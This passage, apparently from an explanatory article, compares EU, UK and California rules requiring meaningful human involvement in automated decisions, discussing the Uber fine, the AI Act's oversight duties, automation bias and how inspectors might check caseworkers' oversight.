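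The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and Uber has since stopped it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber is appealing. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a company spokesperson calls the fine disproportionate and says Uber's policies include human reviews. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's claim that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software blocked on suspicion of fraud, and the regulator has not published a total.

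Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would set out when automated decisions are allowed, and an organisation could automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this abandons a prohibition that has limited exceptions. Member state governments may not want the change either, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft under discussion in the Council appeared to have dropped it from the text. The change was still only a proposal in late August 2026.

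### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software is AI. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that public authorities use to assess claims for benefits. A program that only applies rules written by people, as Avola does in the Dutch city, may fall outside the Act.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, they must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

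Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, although the deployer controls many of the causes. The company that sold Marijke's software can put a warning on her screen, but it can't shorten her queue or tell her supervisor to stop complaining about overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty to make staff aware of the bias, and think the Act's wording allows this.

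These duties don't yet apply. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 member states' representatives confirmed an agreement on amending the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits, credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

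Some systems with sensitive uses can be exempt from the duties. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of decisions, and it meets one of four conditions. One condition is that the system only performs a preparatory task. Another is that it looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already taken and isn't meant to replace or influence their assessment without proper human review.

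Here the provider judges the system's influence before anyone has used it. The same program could have no influence on Henk and complete influence on Marijke, and the provider may not know which of them will use it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can give even a supporting system undue influence. They object that the provider makes this assessment without a regulator checking it in advance. A system exempted from high-risk status this way is also exempt from the duty about automation bias, which might have reduced its influence.

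A system with one of these uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which narrows the exception. A program that scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud is therefore very unlikely to qualify. One that sorts incoming documents by type might, though it could still affect the decision on a claim if it put the decisive payslip in the wrong folder.

### The tests in Britain and California

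The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision. The government can make regulations stating that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

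Under the British wording, clicking to approve a decision without considering it is clearly not enough to make it a human one. But an organisation that fails this test faces milder consequences than in the EU. It may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

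California's privacy regulations describe the person's work in more detail. A decision has human involvement if a reviewer knows how to interpret the automated technology's output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. These businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

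California's test examines what the reviewer does. If Marijke worked for a Californian bank, she would fail it because she doesn't analyse anything. A colleague who studied all the information in every file and had the authority to change the result could pass, even if she often disagreed with the software and always gave way because she assumed it knew better. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the software's score would still determine who gets a loan, because the CJEU looked at how much the score affects the outcome.

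California has also passed SB 947, a law on discipline and dismissal known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He reportedly signed the new one on 30 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says in a press release from his office that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around".

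SB 947 has two thresholds, while Article 22 has one. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, they must arrange a human review, notify the worker and provide access to data. The reviewer must also corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Two thresholds reflect degrees of reliance better than one would, but employers have to work out where "primarily" begins as well as where "solely" does.

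| Rule | What the test looks at | What happens if a decision fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU | Whether the decision is based solely on automated processing, including a score with a determining role | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK | Whether there was meaningful human involvement | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Privacy regulations, California | Whether a reviewer understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the result | Allowed, with duties to inform people and usually to let them opt out |
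| SB 947, California | Whether the employer relied solely or primarily on the system | Sole reliance prohibited, primary reliance allowed with human review |

### What an inspector can check

Regulators and courts look for much the same things under all these rules. BDK Advokati concludes from the Uber case that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance adds that assessors must use their authority to overrule an algorithm when warranted. Regulators and courts usually also expect the person to have enough time to consider the file.

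Suppose an inspector visits the benefits office and examines the records of Marijke, Henk and Pieter, the caseworker who overrides at random.

| | Marijke | Henk | Pieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has authority, training and enough time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can open the full file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of recommendations overridden | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Actually opens the file | No | Yes | No |
| Can explain a decision from the evidence | No | Yes | No |

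The first two rows describe the job, so they are the same for all three. A city could satisfy them by writing a good procedure and giving everyone a day's training. An inspector can identify Marijke, but not Pieter, from the override rate. The log of opened files is enough to identify both, unless Pieter learns to open each file without reading it. The inspector should therefore also pick a few claims at random and ask the caseworkers to explain them.

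A minimum override rate would be a bad legal test. In the version where Saskia overrides good software only when the file plainly contradicts it, she improves on the software's results, yet she overrides just 1.5% of recommendations, not much more than the Polish clerks. If the city learned that regulators treat a low rate as suspicious, the easiest way to raise it would be to hire more people like Pieter.

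### Duties that are hard to enforce

Proving automation bias is harder than proving that nobody opened a file. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a court usually deals with one decision or a few, while psychologists need many to show a bias. If Marijke wrongly refuses one family, a court can't tell from the refusal alone whether she deferred to the software or misread a payslip. Re-creating her working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts who review how the oversight was organised, for example by checking when people approved decisions.

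People may also disagree about whether a decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider warns of unfairness if the selection rate for one group falls below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably decide that such a small difference doesn't show unfairness. A court could hardly conclude that the recruiter showed automation bias by accepting the system's list.

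Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should not treat the duty as just a requirement to print a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Skitka's simulator evidence supports them, since teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Article 14 names automation bias but not the opposite habit of rejecting advice too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as people keep control. But a provider that wants to avoid a fine could then design its system to encourage too many overrides, and the people affected would suffer some of the consequences. If Henk wrongly refuses a family after the system correctly advised approval, the family is no better off because a human made the mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to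 current research on automation bias and other relevant biases, so that providers have to keep up with what works.

Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules cause harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final say, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review the plan.

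The Dutch city that uses Avola promises the public that a human has the final say, but it doesn't know how often the software is wrong, which shows why legitimacy is a real concern. Green's claim about people's abilities is less well supported. A rule based on the assumption that nobody can spot a wrong score would waste the judgement of people like the call workers in Allegheny County.

There is still a good case for keeping the duty. Some organisations automate decisions completely if nothing stops them, as Michigan did with MIDAS. Article 22 also gave the Uber drivers grounds to make the company explain what its staff had done, and Uber lost on three of the four decisions because it couldn't. A weak duty can expose bad practice if the organisation has to prove that it complied. Legislators could add Green's demand for evidence to the duty, and his argument doesn't require them to abolish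 it first.

But compliance doesn't show that people are getting better decisions. Article 22 would not stop every caseworker from ignoring software that is more accurate than they are, as Henk does. If the city prefers the software's accuracy, it could ask for a national law that authorises full automation and have its caseworkers spend their time on families who contest a refusal. The refusal letter could then say that a computer took the decision and explain how to get a person to review it.
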